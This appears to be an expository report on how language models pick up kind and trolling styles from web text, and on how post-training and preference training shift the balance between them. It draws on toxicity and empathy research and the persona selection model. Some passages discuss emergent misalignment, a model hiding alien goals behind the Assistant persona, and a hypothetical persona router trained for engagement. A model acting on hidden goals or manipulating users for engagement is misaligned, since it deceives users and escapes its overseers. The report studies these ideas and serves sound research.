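# Empathy and trolling in language models: what they learn from human conversation on the web, and how developers select between the two

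## How language models are trained, and what empathy and trolling mean here

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by predicting text that people have written. Much of that text comes from the web, and some of it is conversation, such as forum threads, comment sections, and questions and answers between strangers. People in these conversations are sometimes kind to each other and sometimes cruel. Developers then train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant, which is the only form most users encounter.

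Suppose someone posts on a forum, "I am about to have an anxiety attack." One stranger answers, "This must be terrifying. Are you alone right now?" Another answers, "Thanks for the live update, keep us posted." Both replies are believable on a forum, and a model that trains on enough threads like this learns to write both kinds.

### From predicted text to an assistant

The first and longest phase of training is pretraining. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training reduces the sum over all positions t of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t. The formula has no term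 for kindness, so if a forum user answered a post with a mocking reply, training makes that reply more probable after that post, just as it would a kind one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer the person writing to it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Given the anxious forum post, a base model writes whatever tends to follow on such a page, which could be comfort, mockery or a moderator's notice.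 Recent base models have often seen instruction data, though. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included it in the 100 billion tokens of curated text that followed their main run. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it can therefore understate the effect of assistant-style data.

Post-training is everything after that, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and good replies, then train the model to predict the replies using the same next-token method. Lambert describes this stage as teaching format and preparing the model to follow instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses most of the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million SFT examples. About 300,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The rest include large sets of mathematics, reasoning problems and exercises in following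 precise instructions.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) names ethical nuance and sensitivity to context as qualities that are hard to convey through examples, and presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the alternative. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score new replies by how much people would like them. The language model is then trained to write replies that score higher, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If people keep preferring comforting replies to sarcastic ones, comforting replies will score higher, and so would flattering replies if people preferred those.

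Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. Each training item is a prompt with a preferred reply and a rejected one. Training raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this step as the reference point. The Olmo 3 recipe has about 150,000 such pairs. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference training, which Lambert considers largely a matter of style, so it is an obvious place to look for changes in tone. Many recent models, including Olmo 3, then go through another round of reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers.

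Post-training is short compared with the training that precedes it. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days training the base model for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and nine days on post-training. Post-training gives the model a default persona, a consistent set of traits, values and style, as if one speaker were writing. This persona is called the Assistant. According to one theory, the persona selection model, post-training selects the Assistant from many characters the model had already learned in pretraining.

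### Trolling and toxicity

Trolling is harder to define than rudeness because the typical troll pretends to be sincere. In *Trolling in asynchronous computer-mediated communication*, Hardaker based a definition on newsgroup posts in which users discussed who was a troll and why. By this definition, a troll poses as someone who wants to join the group but really aims to disrupt it or stir up conflict for amusement. Unlike an insult, which the target has to recognize, this kind of trolling works when the target misses the intent and answers in earnest. One newsgroup user remarked that a troll who gets no response has failed.

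In *Researching online abuse*, a later briefing based on 80 million words of online interaction, Hardaker (2013) sorted trolling methods into six strategies. Digression, such as telling a Christian group to read Darwin, is at the mild end. Trolls also mock someone's small typing error in a message that has worse ones, insult a singer on a fan page, recommend something dangerous as fun, or write on a child's memorial page that the child deserved to die. The last strategy is open aggression, such as a threat to kill.

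Other researchers define trolling more loosely. In *Anyone Can Become a Troll*, Cheng, Bernstein and colleagues (2017) included flaming, swearing, personal attacks and other behaviour outside a forum's rules, even when it was unintentional. In their large dataset they used flagged posts as a proxy for trolling, so some of what they counted is probably just bad temper. *A Trolling Hierarchy in Social Media* (2017) separates two questions that are usually treated as one: whether the author is malicious, merely teasing or neither, and whether a malicious author hides the aim.

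The most useful definition for language models falls somewhere between these. Trolling is posting meant to provoke, bait or disrupt others, whether or not the words are abusive. When applied to a model, the term means only that the model produces the kind of text a troll would post, which one can recognise without deciding whether the model intends anything.

Toxicity is easier to measure than trolling. It is language that a human rater or a classifier (a program that sorts or scores text) scores as rude, hateful or abusive. A death threat posted to frighten a stranger is both toxic and trolling. "Thanks for the live update, keep us posted" is trolling but contains no toxic words. Swearing at a broken laptop may be scored as toxic, but it isn't trolling because it isn't meant to bait anyone.

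For nearly a decade the standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers submit a short text and get back a score between 0 and 1. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) report in *RealToxicityPrompts*, a widely used test of how readily models produce toxic text, that the classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. They counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5. Other studies use different cut-offs, such as 0.7, and often do not report them.

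Researchers disagree about what the score means. Gehman and colleagues read it as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Jigsaw scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real forum. They argue that the score reflects the classifier's confidence under that artificial split and doesn't reliably measure how severe a comment is or how many readers would object to it, so a comment scored 0.9 need not be nastier than one scored 0.6. Still, the scores often match human judgment. When Gehman and colleagues judged 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with Perspective 88% of the time in pairwise comparisons. Agreement was 80% for text by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which is a reason for some extra caution with machine-written text.

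Perspective also scores each text in isolation, without the post it answers or any information about who is speaking to whom, which is a more serious problem for studying trolling. The live-update reply looks friendly when read alone. Sarcasm, bait and sealioning (endless polite demands for evidence) can go undetected for the same reason. Hartmann and colleagues report that the tool systematically misses implicit hate speech, which depends on background knowledge. They also cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress that human coders had labelled for political incivility. Perspective's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off.

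Jigsaw's tool also flags harmless text. In Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Later studies that Hartmann and colleagues review found that the tool over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hate. It probably relies on surface features such as identity terms and dialect markers. These errors carry over to any training corpus that developers filter with it. Its scores also vary by language. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues found that it wrongly rates German text as more toxic. In another study, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

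Some of the disagreement about which comments are toxic is between people, so a better classifier would not remove it. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that those who had experienced harassment, young adults, and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic.

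Comparisons across years need particular care because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When researchers rescored the same *RealToxicityPrompts* sentences with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody can repeat the old measurements. Perspective was never built to detect trolling as such. Chromium's reference file for the service, *commentanalyzer v1alpha1.comments*, lists a separate "inflammatory" score for comments intended to provoke, but Hartmann and colleagues observe that researchers who use the tool generally keep only the toxicity score.

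### Expressed empathy

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is recognising and understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. *An exploration of trolling behaviours in Australian adolescents* (Marrington, March and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on adults in which people who trolled more had less affective empathy, while cognitive empathy showed no relationship with trolling. That makes sense, since trolling well requires some idea of what will upset the target. A writer or a model can therefore represent someone's distress accurately and still respond cruelly.

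*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) uses "affective empathy" to mean producing a response that suits the other person's emotional state. This definition describes output and does not require any feeling. "Expressed empathy" is the safer term for language models because it means wording that recognises and responds to another's feelings, whether or not the writer feels anything.

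The most common way to score it is EPITOME, a scheme that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, developed with clinical psychologists. It looks for three things in a reply. Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations show an understanding of what the person feels, and explorations ask about what the person has not said. Emotional reactions cover the affective side of empathy, and the other two cover the cognitive side. Each gets a score of 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Sharma and colleagues illustrate the levels with replies to the same anxious post:

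| Mechanism | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply scores zero on all three if it only gives advice ("Try talking to friends"), only gives facts, or is abusive. Researchers therefore can't infer hostility from a low EPITOME score or warmth from a low toxicity score.

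Sharma and colleagues based the scheme on conversations from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 mental-health forums on Reddit. Eight trained annotators scored 10,143 pairs of posts and replies, with fairly good agreement (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A patient, generous answer to a programming question could easily score zero under this scheme. The annotators were not the people in distress, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the empathy a reply expresses may differ from the empathy its recipient perceives.

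Later studies mostly score empathy with classifiers trained on these annotations, which adds another layer of error. Sharma and colleagues' classifier matched the human labels about 80% of the time. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites evidence that such models tend to ignore the original post, which would mean they score sympathetic wording more than whether the response fits the post. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a high overall empathy rating gives little information about how a reply is empathic. A model could get a high rating by using stock phrases of concern without asking the person anything.

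The rest of this report follows the order of training. It starts with the kind and hostile conversation that remains in the training data after developers filter it. It then covers which of those styles the finished model can still produce, and which it produces when nobody asks for a style. The last question is whether removing text, relabeling it or training on chosen replies eliminates the model's ability to write a mocking answer or only makes such an answer less likely.

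## Theory: why a text predictor learns both styles

A model that predicts well has learned to tell friendly threads from hostile ones and to continue each in the same style, even though the pretraining objective has no term for kindness. This holds even when a style is rare in the data, because the surrounding text often indicates when to expect it.

### What a low loss requires

Let p be the distribution of replies in the training data and q the model's distribution. The quantity that pretraining lowers, called the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

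L(q) = −E[log q(reply | context)] = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have, since many replies can follow the same post. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match. Training can't change H(p), so all the improvement comes from moving q closer to p in every context. If strangers on some forum mock 3 of every 100 anxious posts, the best predictor gives mockery a 3% probability there.

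*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) adds that a model in pretraining never sees the consequences of its own output, such as a reader taking offence or feeling better. Mockery is improbable at this stage only because people wrote less of it.

Forum posts seldom carry a label for the writer's character, but they are full of clues to it. If z stands for the kind of speaker, including the speaker's mood, then

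p(reply | context) = Σ over z of p(z | context) × p(reply | context, z)

The first factor is the probability that a given kind of person is speaking, and the second is the probability that such a person would write a given reply. *R²A* (2026), which uses a version of this formula for trained models, calls the two factors persona selection and persona realization. It treats them as a description of behaviour, which need not correspond to separate parts of the network. A predictor that gets the first factor wrong assigns probability to replies the actual speaker would not write, which raises its loss.

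*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) likewise argues that to predict a forum discussion well, a model has to simulate the people in it, with their goals, personalities and writing styles. In the paper's example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continued with David writing a lukewarm reference, which is likely only given his motives. Style alone can also identify a writer. For Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a journalist gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B a 143-word excerpt from an article newer than the model, and it correctly named the author, Timothy B. Lee.

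Neither example proves that the network contains anything like a model of a person. Vocabulary and punctuation carry some of the information that such a model would, and a predictor that relied on them would still predict text better than one that ignored the speaker.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 3% of replies are hostile, and that an earlier insult in the thread is 20 times likelier before a hostile reply than before any other reply. Bayes' rule multiplies the original odds by 20:

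odds of a hostile reply after an insult = (0.03 / 0.97) × 20 ≈ 0.62

probability = 0.62 / (1 + 0.62) ≈ 38%

The insult raises the probability of a hostile reply from 3% to about 38%, though a civil reply is still more likely. In threads that contain an insult, a model that kept predicting 3% would have an average loss of 1.36 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural) on whether the next reply is hostile. A model that predicted about 38% would have a loss of 0.67, about half as much. Training therefore pushes the model to use the insult as a clue, even though hostile replies are rare overall.

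Clues also accumulate. If the forum were known for flame wars, and this independently favoured hostility by five to one, the probability would rise to about 76%. The first words of a reply are clues too, because each token the model writes becomes context for the next, so a reply that opens with sarcasm will probably stay sarcastic.

A text predictor may not learn a very rare style well, because it has a finite number of parameters and a style contributes to the total loss in proportion to how often it occurs. In the Llama test, the model recognised Lee but imitated him badly, and Understanding AI suggests the training data may have contained too few examples of his writing. Base models do better with broad character types that appear often, which probably include the sneering commenter and the stranger who offers comfort.

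### What preference training does to the odds

Preference training starts from this mixture of styles and changes the proportions. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider what would happen if developers trained a model for reward alone. The ideal result would be a model that puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. RLHF avoids this by charging the model for its distance from the original model, π₀:

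J(π) = E[r(reply)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, and β sets the price of moving away from π₀. The same expression can be rearranged as −β × KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z. Since a divergence is never below zero, J is largest when π equals π*, which is

π*(reply | prompt) = π₀(reply | prompt) × exp(r / β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1, so a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Korbak and colleagues interpret this as a Bayesian update in which the original model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), DPO has the same optimum if its assumptions about how people choose between replies hold.

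Z cancels when one compares two kinds of reply, so the new odds are the old odds times exp(reward gap / β). If, for illustration, every hostile reply scores 5β below every other reply, training divides the odds of a hostile reply by exp(5), or about 148. The table also shows a smaller and a larger gap.

| Share of hostile replies | Before preference training | Gap of β | Gap of 5β | Gap of 10β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
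| Neutral thread | 3% | 1.1% | 0.02% | 0.00014% |
| Thread with an insult | 38% | 19% | 0.4% | 0.003% |

With a gap of 5β, about one reply in 4,800 is hostile in the neutral thread and one in 240 in the provoked thread. The insult still multiplies the odds of hostility by 20, as it did in the base model. This assumes raters dislike hostility equally in both threads. If they objected less to hostility after an insult, hostile replies would be more common in the provoked thread.

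This process suppresses a style without erasing it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, for any finite set of options, if the original model gives every option some probability, so does the optimum. The proof sets no minimum for that probability. With a gap of 10β, the neutral thread would get one hostile reply in 700,000, which would be hard to find by ordinary testing. But context can reverse the suppression. With a gap of 5β, a prompt that favoured hostility by about 4,800 to one would bring the neutral thread back to even odds. A request for a scene between two feuding commenters might come close. Raters might also not object to rude lines in such a scene, which would shrink the gap itself.

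A different target would remove a style completely. Korbak and colleagues describe a rule that gives zero probability to any text with a curse word and keeps the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. This rule is well defined because a program can check for curse words, but no comparable check exists for bait or feigned sincerity.

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same optimum for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the reward is correctness. A correct proof earns the same reward whether it is rude or polite, so in the ideal case this stage doesn't change the balance between kind and hostile replies that are equally accurate.

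### Where real training departs from the formula

The reward gap will vary among hostile replies. Korbak and colleagues stress that a reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and they cite two projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time. Raters will nearly always mark down a death threat, but some will take "Thanks for the live update, keep us posted" as friendly. If the average penalty for this kind of quiet trolling were only β, its share in the neutral thread would fall from 3% to 1.1%, so preference training probably removes open abuse much more thoroughly. Preference training can also exaggerate warmth. If stock phrases of sympathy scored 2β above plainer replies, the same formula implies that their odds would rise about sevenfold, whether or not they helped anyone.

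Training may also fail to reach the optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses pass-or-fail rewards, predicts that when β is small, the ideal distribution lies outside what the network can represent, and training drifts toward a handful of high-scoring outputs. A real model could therefore lose more of its hostile replies than the formula implies, and much of the variety in its comforting ones. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given distance. In a run stopped this way, the stopping point may affect the final proportions more than β does.

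The formula also treats every prompt separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them. No training run covers every prompt, so a penalty learned in ordinary chats may carry over weakly to an unusual one. Similarly, if none of the example replies in SFT is hostile, a model that fits them perfectly will write nothing hostile on those prompts, but the examples do not determine what it will write on prompts unlike them.

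### The persona selection model

Predicting how training on some prompts will affect a model's responses to other prompts requires a theory of how the network organises what it has learned. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed that networks organise it largely by character. In pretraining, the model learns to simulate many personas, based on real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.

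On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character, and training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that reply to that prompt. Training on a patient answer to an anxious user should therefore make the model somewhat more patient with angry users and confused programmers too. The theory gives the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious in other contexts.

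In 2026, Marks and colleagues named the general idea and collected evidence for it. They credit it to earlier writers, including Andreas and the pseudonymous janus, both in 2022, and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023. In Asvin G. and Lindsey's summary, janus and Shanahan described a language model as a simulator that can run any character latent in its training data and has no particular identity of its own.

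If the theory is right, a model should learn what it needs to produce both sympathy and cruelty before post-training begins. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports part of this. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations detected emotion as accurately in base models as in their instruction-tuned versions. Post-training rearranged the representations of emotion but did not create them. This is evidence that base models can recognise feelings in a text, but it doesn't show how they will respond to them.

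The theory also predicts that the Assistant will reuse what the model learned about people. Marks and colleagues give examples of human details that developers had no obvious reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits, also supports this prediction.

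A chat-trained model should write as other characters when the context fits them better than it fits the Assistant. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a programming file, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar pattern in entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, so its narrow range as the Assistant does not extend to everything it can write.

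Neither test involved hostile text, so they make the return of a trolling style plausible but don't demonstrate it. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the opening of a recipe for anthrax with no chat formatting, it always changed the subject. Post-training can evidently suppress some content outside the Assistant's turn, at least when the content is extremely harmful. It is unclear whether it also suppresses ordinary rudeness there, which developers have far less reason to train against everywhere.

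A weakness of the theory is that much of its support comes from explaining results that people already knew. According to Understanding AI, the researcher Owain Evans asked AI safety researchers to predict the emergent misalignment results a week before his group published them, and few if any could. The persona account explains those results now, but a successful prediction would have been stronger evidence.

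The persona explanation may also fit some hostile replies better than others. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves the word "persona" for a stable profile that can be identified again later. The Assistant qualifies, but the paper suggests that many other characters a model plays don't. A single nasty comment in a simulated thread may be only a passing style, which the likelihood argument explains without appealing to character.

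### Whether anything other than the persona has goals

In *The persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the theory, Anthropic says it is confident that the theory covers an important part of how current assistants behave. The company is less sure that the theory is complete or will remain a good description. Post-training might give the model goals of its own, beyond those of any character it plays.

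Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether a model has goals apart from those of the characters it plays. At one extreme, the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, holds that the underlying model has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. A warm reply would then be a performance that the model could drop. At the other extreme, the "operating system" view holds that the model is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. In between, post-training might create a simple "router" that picks which character to play. If developers trained such a model to keep users engaged, the router might learn to pick a soothing character for one user and a provocative one for another, even though neither character cares about engagement. Studying the Assistant's personality would not reveal why the tone had changed.

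One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest form of the operating system view. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message from a user who was about to flip a coin. Heads meant the model would solve a dice problem, and tails meant it would help poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected text in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues note that this could reflect goals in the underlying model, or just traits of the Assistant carrying over into everything the model writes. If politeness carries over in the same way, the trolls that an assistant model simulates may be tamer than the people they imitate.

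They think characters explain most of the behaviour mainly because adapting a character that the model can already simulate is a simpler way to fit the post-training data than building a new system of goals. Nearly all of that data consists of dialogues in which the Assistant acts as a helpful, knowledgeable person might. The argument may weaken as post-training grows, because reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go without human games. They had not noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they describe this as an impression.

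### Whether the Assistant is only one character among many

Another objection accepts that the model plays characters but holds that the Assistant has a different status from the others. *The Artificial Self* argues this at length, and *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* does so more briefly in response to a debate between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey. Chalmers had argued that Claude realizes the Assistant rather than role-playing it. Lindsey asked whether, by the same logic, a model that writes John F. Kennedy's lines realizes Kennedy.

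*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* replies that the Assistant fits the facts better than Kennedy does. A model that took itself for Kennedy would soon run into contradictions, since it can't telephone his wife and knows nearly every common programming language. As the Assistant, it meets the users, code interpreters and memory files it expects. Developers choose part of the Assistant's character freely, but the model also draws on what people have written about language models, on the results of its actions during reinforcement learning, and perhaps on information about its own internal states. These sources favour an accurate, coherent self-model. The essay predicts that it would be fairly hard to train a model on many coding tasks and have it still model itself as a 1960s president.

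This objection is weaker for tone than for identity. The essay allows that the evidence leaves some traits open, and that developers can specify those however they like. Temperament seems to be one of them, since a model can't infer from having users and a code interpreter whether to be gentle or sarcastic. An accurate self-model might stop the Assistant from claiming to be human, but the Assistant could still be either gentle or sarcastic.

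Some measurements suggest that the Assistant has a special status. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistant models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base model they tested showed no such gap. When they told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to adopt various personas, entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant. They interpret this as a shift from simulating a character toward acting as one. They also suggest that familiarity contributes, since post-training gives the model far more practice with the Assistant than with personas such as a pirate or scientist. The familiarity explanation fits easily with the persona selection model.

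*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested 25 models with downloadable weights and found that 13 have an internal mark separating their own messages from other text. The mark depends on the role assigned to a message, even if the model didn't write it. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes a functional self from a reusable persona. If this distinction holds, a model could keep the same sense of which messages are its own while their tone changes from sympathetic to hostile.

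## Observation: how people talk to each other online

A base model's share of hostile replies depends on how often people wrote them, and most people misjudge how many users do. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,090 Americans. On average, participants guessed that about 43% of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment over an 18-month period. The figure from platform data was 3.1%.

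Participants understood what counted as toxic. In the second study, 185 people sorted 20 real comments much as the classifier had, yet all but eight of them still overestimated how many users were toxic. Participants in the first study were more accurate about how much the toxic accounts wrote, guessing 38% of everything on Reddit when the true figure was 33%. Lee and colleagues suggest that people see about as much toxic content as they expect but attribute it to far too many users. That reading is generous, because the 33% covers everything those accounts wrote, most of it harmless.

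### Shares of users and shares of text

For *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit*, Kumar, Hancock and colleagues (2022) collected 2.2 billion comments posted between January 2020 and June 2021. They called an account abusive if at least one of its comments scored above 0.9 on Perspective's scale for severe toxicity. The 929,000 abusive accounts wrote 559 million comments, a third of the total. Of these, the researchers counted the comments that scored above 0.8 as toxic. There were 14 million, or 0.8% of all comments on Reddit.

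For a language model, the 0.8% matters much more than the 3.1%. The pretraining loss is a sum over tokens, so an account that posts 500 comments has about 500 times the influence of one that posts a single comment of the same length. The toxic share of the text is

toxic share = Σ over accounts i of wᵢ × tᵢ

where wᵢ is the account's share of all the text and tᵢ is the fraction of its own text that is toxic. As a group, the abusive accounts wrote 33.3% of comments, and 2.5% of what they wrote was toxic, which gives 0.8%. If they had posted no more often than everyone else, the same habits would have made only 0.08% of Reddit's comments toxic. Their high activity therefore multiplies their effect on a model by about ten, but the result is still under 1%.

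Lee and colleagues conclude that small, very active groups produce most harmful content. This needs some qualification, because Kumar's team counted toxic comments only from the 3.1% of accounts that had already posted a severely toxic one, so the count leaves out toxic comments from everyone else. The size of this group also depends heavily on the cut-off for a severely toxic comment. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.7, the share of accounts with at least one such comment rose from 3.1% to 20.6%, and at 0.5 it was 33.1%.

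Even within the 3.1%, serial abusers write little of the toxic text. Kumar and colleagues sorted about half of the abusive accounts into three groups by behaviour. Occasional abusers made up 72% of these accounts and wrote about 70% of the toxic comments, though typically only 2.4% of each account's comments were toxic. Serial abusers wrote 3.1% of the toxic comments. Most of the insults in Reddit training data therefore come from people who also post ordinary comments.

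Other platforms have more toxic text, at least on contentious subjects. In *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024) scored about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. They counted a comment as toxic if Perspective's general toxicity score exceeded 0.6, a looser standard than the Reddit study's.

| Platform | Toxic share of comments, lowest to highest dataset |
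|---|---|
| Reddit | 1% (science) to 9% (news) |
| Facebook | 4% to 6% |
| YouTube | 4% to 7% |
| Twitter | 7% to 8% |
| Usenet, 1989–2005 | 5% to 9% |
| Telegram | 2% to 12% |
| Gab | 13% |
| Voat | 10% to 19% |

Most of these datasets cover news, politics, vaccines or conspiracy theories, so they probably overstate the toxicity of each site as a whole. But Usenet's toxicity is so similar to that of its successors that a corpus of old newsgroup posts would not be noticeably gentler than one of recent tweets.

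*Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) reports a similar range. It looked for comments that broke any of eight rules that nearly all large subreddits enforce, such as those against personal attacks, bigotry and inflammatory political claims. Classifiers picked out suspicious comments from the 97 most popular subreddits, and human annotators checked samples of them. Of the comments still online, 6.25% broke a rule in 2016–17 and 4.28% in December 2020 (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 6.3%). The rate varied widely between communities; in 2016–17 it was 1.1% in r/depression and 14.3% in r/EnoughTrumpSpam, a political forum.

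A reasonable estimate from these studies is that a few per cent of comments on large, moderated sites are hostile. None of the studies measures trolling directly, so they probably miss most of its subtler forms.

### Trolling depends on the situation

Much of the information a model needs to predict trolling is in the thread itself, because trolling doesn't come only from a fixed set of trolls. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 667 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Participants first took a five-minute, 15-question quiz. Half got an easy version (unscramble "PAPHY") and half a hard one (unscramble "DEANYON"). Those with the easy quiz averaged 11.2 correct answers and those with the hard one 1.9, against a stated "average" of 8. A mood questionnaire confirmed that the hard quiz left people angrier, more tense and more tired.

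Everyone then read a short article arguing for Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders and had to post at least one comment. For half of the participants, the discussion opened with three troll posts, and for the other half with three harmless ones. Two experts labelled the 791 resulting posts without knowing which condition each came from. These are the percentages they labelled as trolling:

| | Harmless opening comments | Troll opening comments |
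|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 35% | 47% |
| Hard quiz | 49% | 68% |

Bad mood raised the odds of trolling by 89%, and the troll comments raised them by 68%. Together they roughly doubled the rate, and neither significantly strengthened the other's effect. The baseline of 35% is far above the rates seen on real sites. The experts counted off-topic remarks and mild sarcasm as trolling, and people who would normally have stayed silent had to write something, so the differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

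In *The Distorting Prism of Social Media*, Kim, Guess and colleagues found the same kind of contagion with real comments on many topics. They showed a national sample of Americans news posts from Facebook, with or without the two most-liked comments. When those comments were about as toxic as any in the pool, the average toxicity score of people's own comments rose from 0.21 to 0.33. Civil comments had no significant effect.

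Cheng's team also analysed 16.5 million posts on CNN.com, using reader flags as a proxy for trolling. About a quarter of flagged posts came from users who had never been flagged before. When none of the first four posts in an exchange had been flagged, a fifth post by someone new to the exchange was flagged 2% of the time. The rate rose to 7% if one of the four had been flagged and 49% if all four had. One flagged post multiplies the odds of a flag by almost four, which makes it a weaker clue than the insult in the invented example above. Some of the increase must reflect the subject, since an inflammatory article provokes many of its readers.

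They then trained a simple model to tell flagged posts from others, and measured how often it ranked a random flagged post above a random unflagged one, where chance is 50%. The model scored 74% using the previous five posts in the discussion, and 66% using either the user's identity or the user's whole record of flagged posts. With all the information together, it scored 78%. A language model usually has the earlier posts in its context and rarely has the writer's history, so it usually has the more predictive of the two.

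Individual Reddit accounts also behave differently from one community to another. Kumar and colleagues found that the typical abusive account commented in 27 subreddits but was toxic in only about 13% of them. Most targets of abuse had never interacted with their attackers before. Toxicity also varied with events. At the height of the reaction to the murder of George Floyd in May 2020, the toxic share of comments rose by 30%, but the share of active accounts that were abusive did not change significantly.

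### Kindness in the same threads

Researchers have spent much more effort counting abuse than kindness. *Conversations Gone Alright* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) is an exception. It used word lists and classifiers to count several kinds of helpful or friendly behaviour in Reddit conversations from 2017. Each conversation consisted of a top-level comment and all the replies below it.

| At least one instance in the replies | Share of conversations |
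|---|---|
| Informative answer | 12.2% |
| Thanks | 11.0% |
| Advice or mentoring | 9.5% |
| Laughter | 7.2% |
| Compliment | 0.45% |
| Toxic reply (score above 0.5) | 13.9% |
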